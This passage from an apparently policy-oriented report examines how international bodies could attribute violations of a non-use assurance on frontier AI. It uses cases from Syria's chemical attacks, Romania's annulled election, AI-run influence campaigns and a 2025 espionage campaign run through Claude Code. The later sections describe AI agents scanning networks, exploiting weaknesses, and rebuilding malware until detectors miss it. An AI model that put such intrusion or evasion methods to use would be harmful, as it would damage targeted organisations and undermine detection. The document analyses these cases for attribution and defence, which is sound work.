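The accused side's story also changed. Two days after the attack, Russian officers said they had found no sign of chemical weapons in Douma. A year later, Russia no longer disputed that the cylinders might have contained chlorine. Syria had taken the cylinders away for its own investigation but never shared the results, and in July 2021 it reported that the cylinders no longer existed.

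### Penalties that did not wait for proof

The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian military sites on 14 April 2018, a week after the Douma attack and a week before inspectors took their first sample there. The OPCW took almost five years to name Syria as responsible. Its finding could still persuade doubters and support later prosecutions, but it played no part in the decision to bomb, which was the most forceful response to the attack.

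Britain followed a similar order after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury in March 2018. British scientists identified the agent, and the government asked the OPCW to check their finding. Shany and Schmitt (2020), in *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations*, point out that Britain wanted the OPCW's credibility and did not need its help with the chemistry. Even so, Britain's allies had expelled more than a hundred Russian diplomats two weeks before the OPCW published its summary. A restraining state with fewer allies might have to wait for the independent finding before anyone acted.

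The OPCW's own penalty was mild. In April 2021, after the team's first two reports, members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, the first time they had punished a member this way. The European Union imposed sanctions on officials and scientists linked to the weapons. Russia had already blocked attempts in the Security Council to refer Syrian crimes to the International Criminal Court. According to Rudaw, when the Douma report appeared, the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, said the world now knew the facts and it was up to other countries to act.

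### What Syria's new government revealed

President Bashar al-Assad fled the country on 8 December 2024. The following February, a member of the identification team entered Syria for the first time. By March the new authorities were giving OPCW inspectors "unfettered access", according to The Star's *Chemical weapons inspectors granted access to Assad-era sites in Syria, say sources* (2025). In September the authorities gave the identification team official documents.

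These documents concerned an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, in which a chlorine cylinder injured 35 people whom the team could name. In January 2026 the team attributed the attack to a Syrian air force helicopter (OPCW (2026)). Security and logistical problems had kept the investigators from visiting the town, and their experts thought they would find little there after nine years. But unlike in the Douma case, they had the cylinder itself, which the OPCW had held since April 2017. A state that suspects a breach of a non-use assurance should give copies of its evidence to a neutral custodian at once, before it knows what they prove.

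The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) counts six attacks that the team has so far attributed to Assad's forces. The team has also blamed the Islamic State for a mustard gas attack, which makes it harder to dismiss the team as a tool of Assad's enemies.

In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of chemical weapons that Assad's government had never declared (Arab News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that they included rockets similar to those that hit Ghouta. The SNHR argues that a substance found with them also ties the state's weapons programme to Ghouta and to attacks in 2017. More may turn up, because Syria had declared 26 sites and the OPCW has heard of over 100 others that may have been involved in the programme (Scoop, *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical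 Weapons Destruction*). In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights (Naharnet, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026).

The new government has an interest in blaming the old one, but hidden stocks of ageing munitions would be hard to fake, and they fit what the team had concluded from outside. Investigators saw them only because the old government fell, and a restraining state can't count on that happening in Washington or Beijing.

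### From concrete to log files

In some ways, digital evidence would suit an international body better than chemical samples do. Testing a chemical sample uses up part of it, but many laboratories can each examine an exact copy of a log file. They can confirm that their copies match by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the file that change if anyone alters a single character.

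But a hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was computed. The intruder or the victim could have edited the log before then. In Douma, the inspectors chose and collected most of the samples themselves, and nobody could have known in advance which piece of wood they would pick, but investigators of a cyberattack usually have to accept whatever the victim gives them.

The parties to a non-use assurance could reduce this problem before any attack. For example, power companies and ministries in the restraining state could send a hash of each day's logs to the investigating body, which would not need to read the logs. After a blackout, the body could use the hashes to check that the logs it received were the ones that existed on the day. Anyone inventing an attack would have had to start faking the records while it was supposedly happening. The body could also mix in control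 samples of malware whose authors it already knows, and check whether its analysts identify those authors correctly.

In Douma, the OPCW team could narrow the suspects to two air forces because nobody else was flying there. Cyberattack investigators have no good equivalent to this evidence. Banks (2019) notes in *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* that they can trace the machines more easily than they can establish which state is responsible. An international body that investigated cyberattacks as carefully as the OPCW investigates chemical attacks would probably often confirm an attack but fail to name a state.

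Digital evidence also tends to reveal how it was obtained. Syria learned nothing about Western spying from chlorinated concrete, but a file from the attacker's own server reveals the access used to get it. American officials faced this problem after the Sony attack.

### Secrets that a trusted body could keep

Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this problem a disclosure dilemma in their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). They argue that states often know another state has broken a rule but stay silent because the proof would expose an agent, a satellite's abilities or a tapped line. The violator then escapes punishment. Their solution is an international organisation that can receive the intelligence, protect it, check it against other evidence and announce a conclusion in its own name.

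The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began to work this way in the early 1990s. In 1993 its director, Hans Blix, showed the board American satellite pictures of sites where North Korea appeared to be hiding nuclear waste. The pictures supported what the agency's own inspectors already suspected from their samples.

Carnegie and Carson recognise that the countries with the best spies gain influence over the organisation by choosing which secrets to share, and that other countries may then stop seeing it as neutral. The organisation must therefore be able to reject intelligence it receives. In 2003 the IAEA examined documents from the United States that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger, and reported within weeks that they were forgeries.

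The OPCW's identification team gives most outside information its highest level of protection, and the public versions of its reports leave out some names and passages. But every member state can get the missing paragraphs, and for the Douma report those members included Syria and Russia. An intelligence service that helps the team must therefore assume that the accused will read whatever the team cites. The service can more safely offer a tip that leads investigators to evidence they can cite openly. In the hypothetical power cut, a neutral body might learn from the intercepted call about the substations which maintenance account to examine, and could then build its case from the logs.

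A body that holds secrets also becomes a target for espionage. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. A body investigating a leading AI power would face an adversary at least as capable.

### Proposals for a cyber attribution body

Several groups have proposed a body that would investigate cyberattacks much as the OPCW's team investigates chemical attacks. In 2014 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggested a council of states that would investigate and could refer cases to other bodies. Microsoft proposed a panel of international experts in 2016, and then commissioned a study from the research organisation RAND. That study, *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), proposed a consortium independent of all governments.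 It would investigate when a victim asked, publish its findings and develop common ways of expressing confidence. The Internet Governance Project (2017) explains that the consortium's members would come from rival blocs so that no one could easily accuse it of serving one of them.

RAND's consortium could start without any state's permission, which is a great practical advantage. But it would have no power to demand records, and intelligence services would be reluctant to share secrets with a private body. Many of the experts it would want also work for American companies, which would be awkward if the United States were the accused.

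Shany and Schmitt define the idea more loosely, as any multinational and diverse body that identifies those behind hostile cyber operations, whether its staff are officials or private experts. They want it to supplement national attributions without replacing them, and to draw on evidence from both government agencies and companies, which might solve the problem of access. But after workshops with officials and academics, they concluded that states with strong cyber capabilities had little interest in such a body. Those states can already investigate for themselves and rally allies. Weaker states were more receptive, and a restraining state presumably would be too.

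An AI bargain might change this. The leading powers have had no reason to accept an investigator, because nobody offered them anything in return. A restraining state is offering to give up frontier AI, so it can make accepting an investigator a condition of the deal. The assuring state would benefit too, since an investigator can clear it of a false accusation.

The UN's talks on cyber security are unlikely to produce an investigator soon. In 2021 all member states endorsed the experts' norms of 2015, including the one on substantiating accusations. CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* argues that agreement on norms has not been enough by itself. In July 2025 the members decided to continue the talks in a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism, which can discuss norms and help states build their defences but has no investigators. It works by consensus, so a single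 state could block a proposal to add them. Two governments negotiating a non-use assurance would need only each other's consent to appoint investigators. They could choose a small team from countries that both accept, and let it practise on ordinary intrusions before it has to judge a breach.

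## Romania's annulled election of 2024 and the attribution of influence operations

An influence operation is a covert campaign to change what people in another country believe or how they vote. It leaves posts, payments and votes, most of which look like ordinary politics, rather than the physical damage that investigators can examine after a chemical attack or power cut. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election after intelligence services alleged such an operation. Two years later, Romanians were still arguing about whether Russia was behind it.

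### From the first round to the annulment

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent and critic of NATO, won the first round on 24 November 2024 with 22.94% of the vote. Polls had put him below 1% at the start of that month. He declared that he had spent nothing and campaigned almost entirely online, mainly on TikTok, which has nearly 9 million users in a country of 19 million. These figures come from *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), a study by VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online.

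On 2 December the Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result. President Klaus Iohannis declassified several intelligence notes on 4 December, and on 6 December, two days before the runoff, the court unanimously annulled the whole election. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) calls the ruling unprecedented in European constitutional history and deeply concerning, because the same judges had declined to annul the vote four days earlier.

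The most detailed notes came from the Romanian Intelligence Service, the domestic intelligence agency. Its *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) describes 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Organisers on the messaging app Telegram told supporters which videos, hashtags and emoji to post, and how to alter copied videos so that TikTok would treat them as original. One Romanian programmer paid $381,000 in a month to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu.

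In *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), the service wrote that a state actor had "allegedly" coordinated the accounts, but did not name the state. It also counted more than 85,000 attempted cyberattacks on election systems. Their scale and methods suggested a state sponsor, but the service said it had no clear data on who the attacker was or whether the attacks affected the election. The foreign intelligence service described Romania as a target of aggressive Russian "hybrid" actions, according to Agerpres' *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024). This suggests that Russia had a motive and a record of such actions, but does not connect it to these accounts.

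Reuters' *Romanian parliament sees evidence of election meddling, committee says* (2024) reported that the documents offered little concrete evidence of direct Russian involvement, which Russia denied. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), a hostile commentary, argued that they contained none.

According to OSW's *Romania* (2024), the judges found that Georgescu's campaign had used digital technologies in ways that broke electoral law, hidden its funding and denied the other candidates an equal chance. A Romanian candidate could have done all of this without foreign help, so the judges did not need to decide whether Russia was responsible.

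### The governing party's influencers

One part of the alleged operation turned out to have a domestic sponsor. Romania's Ministry of Internal Affairs had reported that influencers on about 130 TikTok accounts followed a set script about the qualities a president should have. They used the hashtag "balance and verticality" and did not name a candidate. Supporters then filled the comments with Georgescu's name.

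Two weeks after the annulment, the Romanian news site Snoop, citing a source at the tax authority, reported that the National Liberal Party had paid for these videos. The party was then in government and had its own candidate. Its contractor, Kensington Communication, had recruited the 130 influencers, and the videos drew 2.4 million views, according to Euronews (2024).

Kensington denied promoting Georgescu and filed a criminal complaint. It said its hashtag had been "balance and sincerity" and that someone had changed it on FameUp, the marketplace where it hired the influencers, according to SpotMedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*. If so, someone hijacked a campaign the Liberals had paid for, but it is not known who.

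*The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a report by Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee, describes the whole alleged Russian campaign as funded by another Romanian party. That goes too far, because Snoop's reporting covers the influencer videos but doesn't explain the Telegram channels, the programmer's payments or the fake accounts that TikTok later removed. The mistake was easy to make, since Romania's government had presented all of these as one operation.

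People on both sides of the dispute have tended to treat three claims as one: that coordinated accounts existed, that a foreign state ran them, and that they changed the result. The evidence for each claim is very different.

### Did coordinated accounts exist?

According to VIGINUM, TikTok removed a network of 27,199 fake accounts that had promoted the nationalist party AUR and, to a lesser extent, Georgescu, mostly through comments. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* for the first quarter of 2025 describes a separate network of 658 Facebook accounts that posed as Romanians and commented on the pages of politicians and news outlets. Meta traced that network to Romania itself and found that most of its comments got no response from real users.

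The intelligence service's figure of 25,000 accounts has weaker support. On 7 December 2024 TikTok told the European Commission that it had "not found, nor been presented with, any evidence" of such a network associated with Georgescu's campaign, according to documents that the House Judiciary Committee obtained. TikTok had a reason to deny that the network existed, since European regulators were asking whether it had failed to police the election, but it also had the best data.

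The service found no shared internet addresses among the 25,000 accounts and no technical traces linking the devices behind the campaign. It took this as a sign of a careful operator. But 25,000 independent supporters would have left the same pattern, so the finding does little to distinguish a covert network from genuine support.

Coordinated accounts can also belong to sincere people. TikTok examined 1,183 accounts that used one of the campaign's hashtags and concluded that 76 existed only to promote Georgescu. Most of the others belonged to real people who had posted voluntarily. TikTok told Romanian officials that the whole effort was the work of "coordinated volunteers". Organising volunteers on Telegram is normal campaigning unless someone hides who is paying for it or a foreign government is giving the instructions.

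### Did a foreign state run them?

VIGINUM followed one foreign lead, emails that some influencers had received from FA Agency, a supposedly South African company that offered €1,000 for a video. The newspaper Le Monde found that FA Agency was a front for the Polish branch of a company that markets online casinos. VIGINUM's analysts then used shared servers, job advertisements and a street address to link that company to an advertising agency in Kyiv whose director had publicly supported Ukraine against Russia. They did not conclude that Ukraine was involved. Marketing companies work for many clients, and a sponsor could hire one in an enemy's capital to make the enemy look responsible. In February 2025 VIGINUM concluded that the sponsor of the pro-Georgescu campaign remained unknown.

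Prosecutors made a stronger case that September. Prosecutor General Alex Florența said investigators had identified four companies that targeted Romanians during the campaign, all with clear links to Russia and some based there, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). The network first used more than 2,000 Facebook pages, advertising and copies of trusted news sites to build an audience for anti-government stories. It switched to supporting Georgescu as the vote approached, according to the Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania’s Annulled Election*.

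President Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election in May 2025, said that until this report the authorities had had no proof of Russian interference through advertising, as Dumitrescu reported in *Romania has solid proof of Russian involvement in presidential campaign, president says*. That proof came nine months after the annulment and concerned different accounts from the 25,000 on TikTok.

The prosecutors' findings make Russian involvement likely, but a company with links to Russia is not necessarily acting for the Russian state. Under the International Law Commission's rules, an accuser would have to show that Moscow instructed the companies or controlled what they did. Dan has said that Romania's services can recognise signs of Russian interference, but that proving it is much harder and sometimes takes three to five years, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian president promises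 report on 2024 cancelled elections*.

No court has tested the evidence about Russia either. Georgescu is on trial with the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others, but the charge against him is complicity in an attempted coup. In August 2026, Romania's High Court allowed that trial to proceed (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*).

Dan promised a full public report by January 2026, then by April, then later in the year. On 27 November, four days after AUR published more than 400 pages attacking the annulment, he said that the court had annulled the election because of opaque funding and promotion and the abuse of social networks, not because of Russian influence (Nitu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). Hours later he added that Russia had nevertheless tried to manipulate the election. On 3 December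 he said that the coming report would detail Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu and Dinu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan*). His account of the court's reasoning is defensible, but many Romanians had heard for two years that Russia was the reason.

### Did they change the result?

Nobody has shown that the campaign changed the result. VSquare, a network of investigative journalists, notes that neither the court nor the intelligence services examined how the operation affected voting. The prosecutors' 2025 report did not provide that analysis either. VIGINUM's analysts cautioned that online visibility alone is not enough to explain why people vote for a candidate.

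The answer also depends on whether the result in question is Georgescu's place in the runoff or his opponent's. The third-placed candidate, Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu, finished about 350,000 votes behind Georgescu. An investigator who claimed that the campaign put Georgescu in the runoff would have to show that it won him roughly that many votes, or one in six of his total, assuming that those people would otherwise have stayed at home or chosen a minor candidate. But Ciolacu missed second place by fewer than 3,000 votes, so a campaign far too weak to explain Georgescu's success could still have decided who would face him.

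Călin Georgescu's rise in the polls coincided with the surge on TikTok, but each could have contributed to the other. He could also appeal to widespread discontent, and the runner-up, Elena Lasconi, had run against the political establishment too. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare voters who saw the TikTok campaign with similar voters who did not.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady and colleagues, 2023) came close to this for an earlier Russian operation. The study combined a survey of about 1,500 Americans, whom pollsters had questioned several times during the 2016 election, with the posts that appeared in their Twitter feeds. The researchers found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts, and they found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes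 or voting. They could do this only because the survey was already under way. A restraining state could commission a similar panel before each election and ask its members for permission to record what they see online.

A court should ask for such evidence before annulling an election. In March 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that judges should annul elections only as a last resort, when irregularities can be shown to have affected the outcome. Romania's court did not show this, and its decision had harmful consequences. In one poll, 62% of Romanians called the annulment a bad decision, and by January 2026 another poll found that Georgescu was the country's most trusted politician. Marin (2026) reports in *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal* that prosecutors are now investigating the annulment after 600 complaints.

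A non-use assurance could avoid the problem by banning covert influence whether or not it works. The assuring state would promise not to run, pay for or direct accounts or influencers that hide its role from the other country's public. The victim would then have to show that the campaign existed and that the assuring state was responsible for it, but not that it changed any votes. The campaign's effects would still matter in choosing a response. A campaign that reached 400 people might justify a protest, but few allies would accept it as a reason to restart a frontier AI programme.

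### How much AI was involved

AI seems to have played a small part in Romania. Neither of the domestic service's two notes mentions it, although the first refers several times to TikTok's algorithms. VIGINUM mentions AI-generated content only when discussing English- and French-language content farms elsewhere. The court did cite the use of "artificial intelligence" in Georgescu's campaign, and Florența later spoke of a flood of AI-made messages meant to raise tension. But the best-documented parts of the operation relied on people: influencers who followed a script, volunteers who took instructions and commenters who repeated a name.

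If a leading AI power had run the same campaign against a restraining state, it could have truthfully said that it hardly used AI. A promise that covered only AI-run persuasion would therefore not have applied to most of the campaign.

### Campaigns run with AI

AI developers have since caught campaigns that relied much more heavily on their models. In *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025), Anthropic describes a commercial service that used its model Claude to manage more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X. Claude wrote the accounts' posts and decided whether each account should comment on, like, share or ignore real users' posts. The fake accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. The operator seemed to have clients in several countries and pushed moderate-sounding views on subjects such as European energy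 and Kenyan development. Anthropic thought the work resembled state-backed campaigns but could not confirm that any state was paying for it.

OpenAI has sometimes had better evidence because operators used ChatGPT to write internal documents. *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a network, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts and replies to them, so that the posts appeared to have started a discussion. The operators also used it to draft performance reviews that described how they ran the campaign, and the accounts' behavior matched those descriptions. The report also describes a campaign, probably of Russian origin, that generated German-language posts about Germany's 2025 election. The campaign's Telegram channel had 1,755 subscribers, and one of its X accounts had about 27,000 followers.

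In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. Weeks later the user asked it to edit a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead using other tools. OpenAI's investigators found matching posts online, but few people had engaged with them.

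As far as anyone can tell, these campaigns reached small audiences. But developers can report only what they catch on their own systems, and successful operators presumably hide their activity better or use open-weight models instead.

### Recognising AI-written text

People are often bad at recognising political posts written by AI. In *LLMs Among Us*, Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner (2024) had 36 people discuss world politics on a private social network with both humans and AI-run accounts. They knew that some accounts were AI, but correctly identified accounts as human or AI only 42% of the time. The experiment was small, and its models are now old.

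Practice with AI writing tools seems to help people recognize AI-generated text. For *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired five people who often used AI for writing and showed them 300 articles. Their majority verdict was wrong on only one article, even though some of the AI texts had been paraphrased to disguise them. This result may not apply to influence campaigns, which consist largely of short comments rather than full articles.

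Short AI-written posts are also hard to detect with software. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan and colleagues had nine open-weight models write replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. A classifier could tell these replies from human ones with 70 to 80% accuracy, largely because their emotional tone differed from that of the human replies.

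An AI-text detector is of limited use on comments under a political video because most of them are written by people. If 5,000 of 100,000 comments come from AI, and the detector is right 80% of the time about both kinds, it will flag 4,000 AI comments and 19,000 human ones. More than four in five of the flagged comments would come from real people, who would be understandably angry if their government called them foreign bots. The detector can still help analysts decide which groups of accounts to examine.

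Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not identify who sponsored a campaign. Voters and candidates use chatbots to write and translate their own posts, so AI-written text is not by itself a sign of a covert campaign, let alone a foreign one. In Romania, payments, Telegram instructions, account records and company registrations were more useful evidence, and investigators would need the same evidence if AI had written every comment.

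### How persuasive AI is

AI can change political opinions in experiments, especially in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Chatting with a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a short message it had written. A model that combined the most persuasive training and instructions moved people's agreement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, mainly by making many factual claims. The more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little to their persuasiveness.

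Effects on candidate choice are smaller, at least in the United States. For *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, a larger shift than researchers usually find for political advertisements. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

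The participants in these experiments were paid for their attention, whereas a covert campaign must first get strangers to read its posts or answer its messages. The networks that OpenAI and Meta exposed mostly failed at this. A fake account that could hold long private conversations with thousands of voters might do better. It would also be harder to detect, because outside researchers cannot see private messages.

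AI may help ordinary propaganda more by making it cheaper to produce than by making it more persuasive. Wack and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, studied a website with Russian ties that began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles in September 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive and credible as its earlier articles.

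### The US military's campaign against Chinese vaccines

Leading democracies run covert influence campaigns too. From the spring of 2020 to mid-2021, the US military used fake social media accounts to turn people in the Philippines against Chinese medical aid, including the Sinovac vaccine, the first that most Filipinos could get. Bing and Schectman (2024) exposed this for Reuters in *Pentagon Ran Secret Anti-Vax Campaign to Undermine China During Pandemic*, identifying at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions from former US officials. The military also told Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatin. Nobody has shown how many people refused a vaccine as a result, and the reporting does not suggest that AI was involved.

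The Philippine government learned of the campaign from journalists, about three years after it ended. Facebook had noticed the fake accounts in 2020 and complained privately to the Pentagon, but did not tell the Philippines. When Reuters asked X about the accounts in 2024, the company concluded from activity patterns and internal data that they belonged to a coordinated campaign, and removed them. The reporters also had inside sources, including contractors and military officers, who could identify who had run it.

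In a June 2024 letter to the Philippine government, the Pentagon admitted that it had questioned the safety and effectiveness of Sinovac's vaccine and conceded "missteps", Reuters reported the following month. Belgium never received a similar admission from Britain. The Pentagon's admission came after the operation was over and the story was already public, and no known penalty followed.

The campaign targeted people in the Philippines even though the country is a treaty ally of the United States. Its main target was China, whose reputation it was meant to damage. An assuring state could run a similar campaign in a restraining state and claim that it was aimed at a rival. The promise should therefore cover any covert campaign directed at the restraining state's public, whoever it is meant to hurt, and should explicitly name military propaganda units and their contractors. Platforms should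 also have to tell the targeted government when they find such a network, because in this case Facebook told only the government that was running it.

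## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude: the AI developer as witness

Facebook noticed the Pentagon's fake accounts years before the Philippine government learned of them. An AI developer can similarly notice spies using its model before their target does, because an agent running on the developer's computers can leave it a record of every instruction and reply. In November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its model Claude to spy.

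### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company noticed in mid-September. Hackers had used Claude Code, an agent that Anthropic sells mainly for programming, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators closed accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

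Human operators chose the targets. Claude then scanned networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. The operators approved the move from scanning to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what data to copy out.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the pace and volume of requests, which reached several operations a second, but did not explain how it weighed brief human decisions against hours of scanning. In one of its examples, a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing work that took Claude one to four hours, and in another, 5 to 20 minutes on a database theft that took Claude two to six hours. The human share of the time was at most about 14% in both examples, which fits the estimate.

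For a non-use assurance, the people's decisions matter more than the exact percentage. They picked the victims and approved the attacks, so a promise banning only fully autonomous hacking would not have covered this campaign.

### What the victims could not see

A victim would have seen scans and login attempts from unfamiliar servers, mostly made with security tools that anyone can download. The victim could at most have guessed from the speed of this activity that an AI agent was involved. Anthropic knew, because it had the model's instructions and output.

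The company could also see that the same hackers were attacking some 30 organisations, while each victim knew only about its own network. Some of those that kept the hackers out may not have noticed the attempt. The records also showed what the hackers wanted, since someone who asks for stolen files sorted by intelligence value is probably spying, not preparing sabotage. A victim can seldom tell this from its own logs.

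But Anthropic concedes in its report that it could see only how the hackers used Claude, not the work they did by hand or with other models. It found signs that they had passed their access on to other teams, whose later activity may not appear in Claude's records.

Claude's mistakes made the records less reliable. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery. A log of Claude reporting a successful break-in is therefore weak proof until somebody checks the victim's systems. The logs and the victim's records are much stronger evidence together, as were the Belgacom malware and the documents Snowden leaked.

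Account records are also poor evidence of who is using an account. Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from its services, so the hackers presumably hid who they were. In a later case, described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), criminals stole the keys that a company used to access AI models, then used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account behind those attacks belonged to an innocent customer. A state could frame another country's ministry in the same way.

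### An accusation without indicators

Anthropic said in a blog post that it assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, according to Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025). But it did not name the targets or explain how it had noticed the attack and identified the hackers, as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking groups and their methods, more cautiously describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". Anthropic's 2026 report calls the campaign "suspected state-sponsored".

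Security experts complained mainly that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that other organisations therefore could not check whether the same hackers had attacked them. He contrasts this with a recent advisory on Chinese espionage from the US government and its partners, which included detailed indicators. He also doubts that the hackers could have got Claude to work as reliably as Anthropic's report implied, and suggests that Claude's errors might explain why so few attacks succeeded.

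His doubts about reliability have not held up well. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI had carried out or coordinated most of the operations in its latest set of cases. The complaint about indicators still stands, though they would have been less useful than usual in this case because the hackers relied on common tools. The file signatures of those tools would also match the work of any firm paid to test a client's defences. Server addresses and dates would have helped more.

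Anthropic also had commercial interests in the story. Its report urges security teams to use AI for defence, and Anthropic sells to that market. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that Anthropic's 2026 report accuses the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models. But companies don't like to announce that spies used their products, so it is easy to believe that the campaign happened. That reluctance gives little reason to believe that the Chinese state was behind it.

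China's government had nothing specific to rebut. The day after the report came out, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the details and dismissed "groundless accusations that has no evidence", according to the ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025).

Anthropic gave outsiders more to check in September 2026, when it reported a Russian espionage operation against Ukrainian and other European targets. It named the hackers' malware, gave one operator's online nickname and included a section of indicators. The report also reproduces snippets of malicious code and of the hackers' instructions to the model, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Microsoft had already published its own account of one of the group's methods, which involved hotel Wi-Fi, so part of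 Anthropic's account has independent support.

Indicators may soon go out of date too quickly to be much help. The Russian group used agents to watch for security products that detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware until those products no longer detected it. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses another group, SilkParasite, which seems to have used AI to help build seven families of spying tools in several programming languages. Two of the families share a design but almost no code structure, possibly because the hackers gave an AI model the same specification twice. Uren expects such methods to make it much harder to tell which attacks come from the same group. The developer's records will matter more as the traces in victims' networks become less informative.

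### A witness under the accused state's control

In 2025 Anthropic, an American company, accused its own government's main rival of espionage. Within two weeks, three Republican chairmen had asked the company to testify about what they called a "partially autonomous" operation, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Anthropic's Logan Graham testified at the hearing on 17 December, whose official record is *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025).

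If a restraining state suspected the United States, it would need a company like Anthropic to give evidence against its own government. The restraining state's parliament could not summon the company's staff. The American government could order them to keep quiet, and the company might not want to lose the government as a large customer. The company might also have no evidence to give if the military ran the model on a classified network that the company could not monitor. A state laboratory would be an even less promising witness, because the suspected state would own it.

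Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of its services. But it set that policy itself and can change it. An operation that its own government ordered under a contract might not count as misuse.

The law does little to fill this gap. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and their providers to keep the logs and report serious incidents. But the Act applies in stages, and it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which matter most here. The parties to a non-use assurance would have to create the duty themselves. For example, the assuring state could allow its developers to answer an investigating body's questions and promise not to punish them for it.

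Even a willing developer can miss things. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows how many others it missed. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, a developer did not know what its own models had done.

### Hacking with models that anyone can download

When hackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer has no record of what they do. In August 2026 TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, said that Chinese state-affiliated groups were doing this with models from DeepSeek and other developers. It said the groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for some of the work. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a group called Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write code that exploits security flaws, and another,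 Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains.

TeamT5 had obtained scripts and logs from the hackers' operations. Without such records, investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used. Even TeamT5 could say only that a third group, Huapi, had probably used DeepSeek to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. The evidence that AI caused the rise in attacks is weaker than the evidence that hackers used it. New orders from Beijing could also have doubled the number of attacks, and the news report gives no totals.

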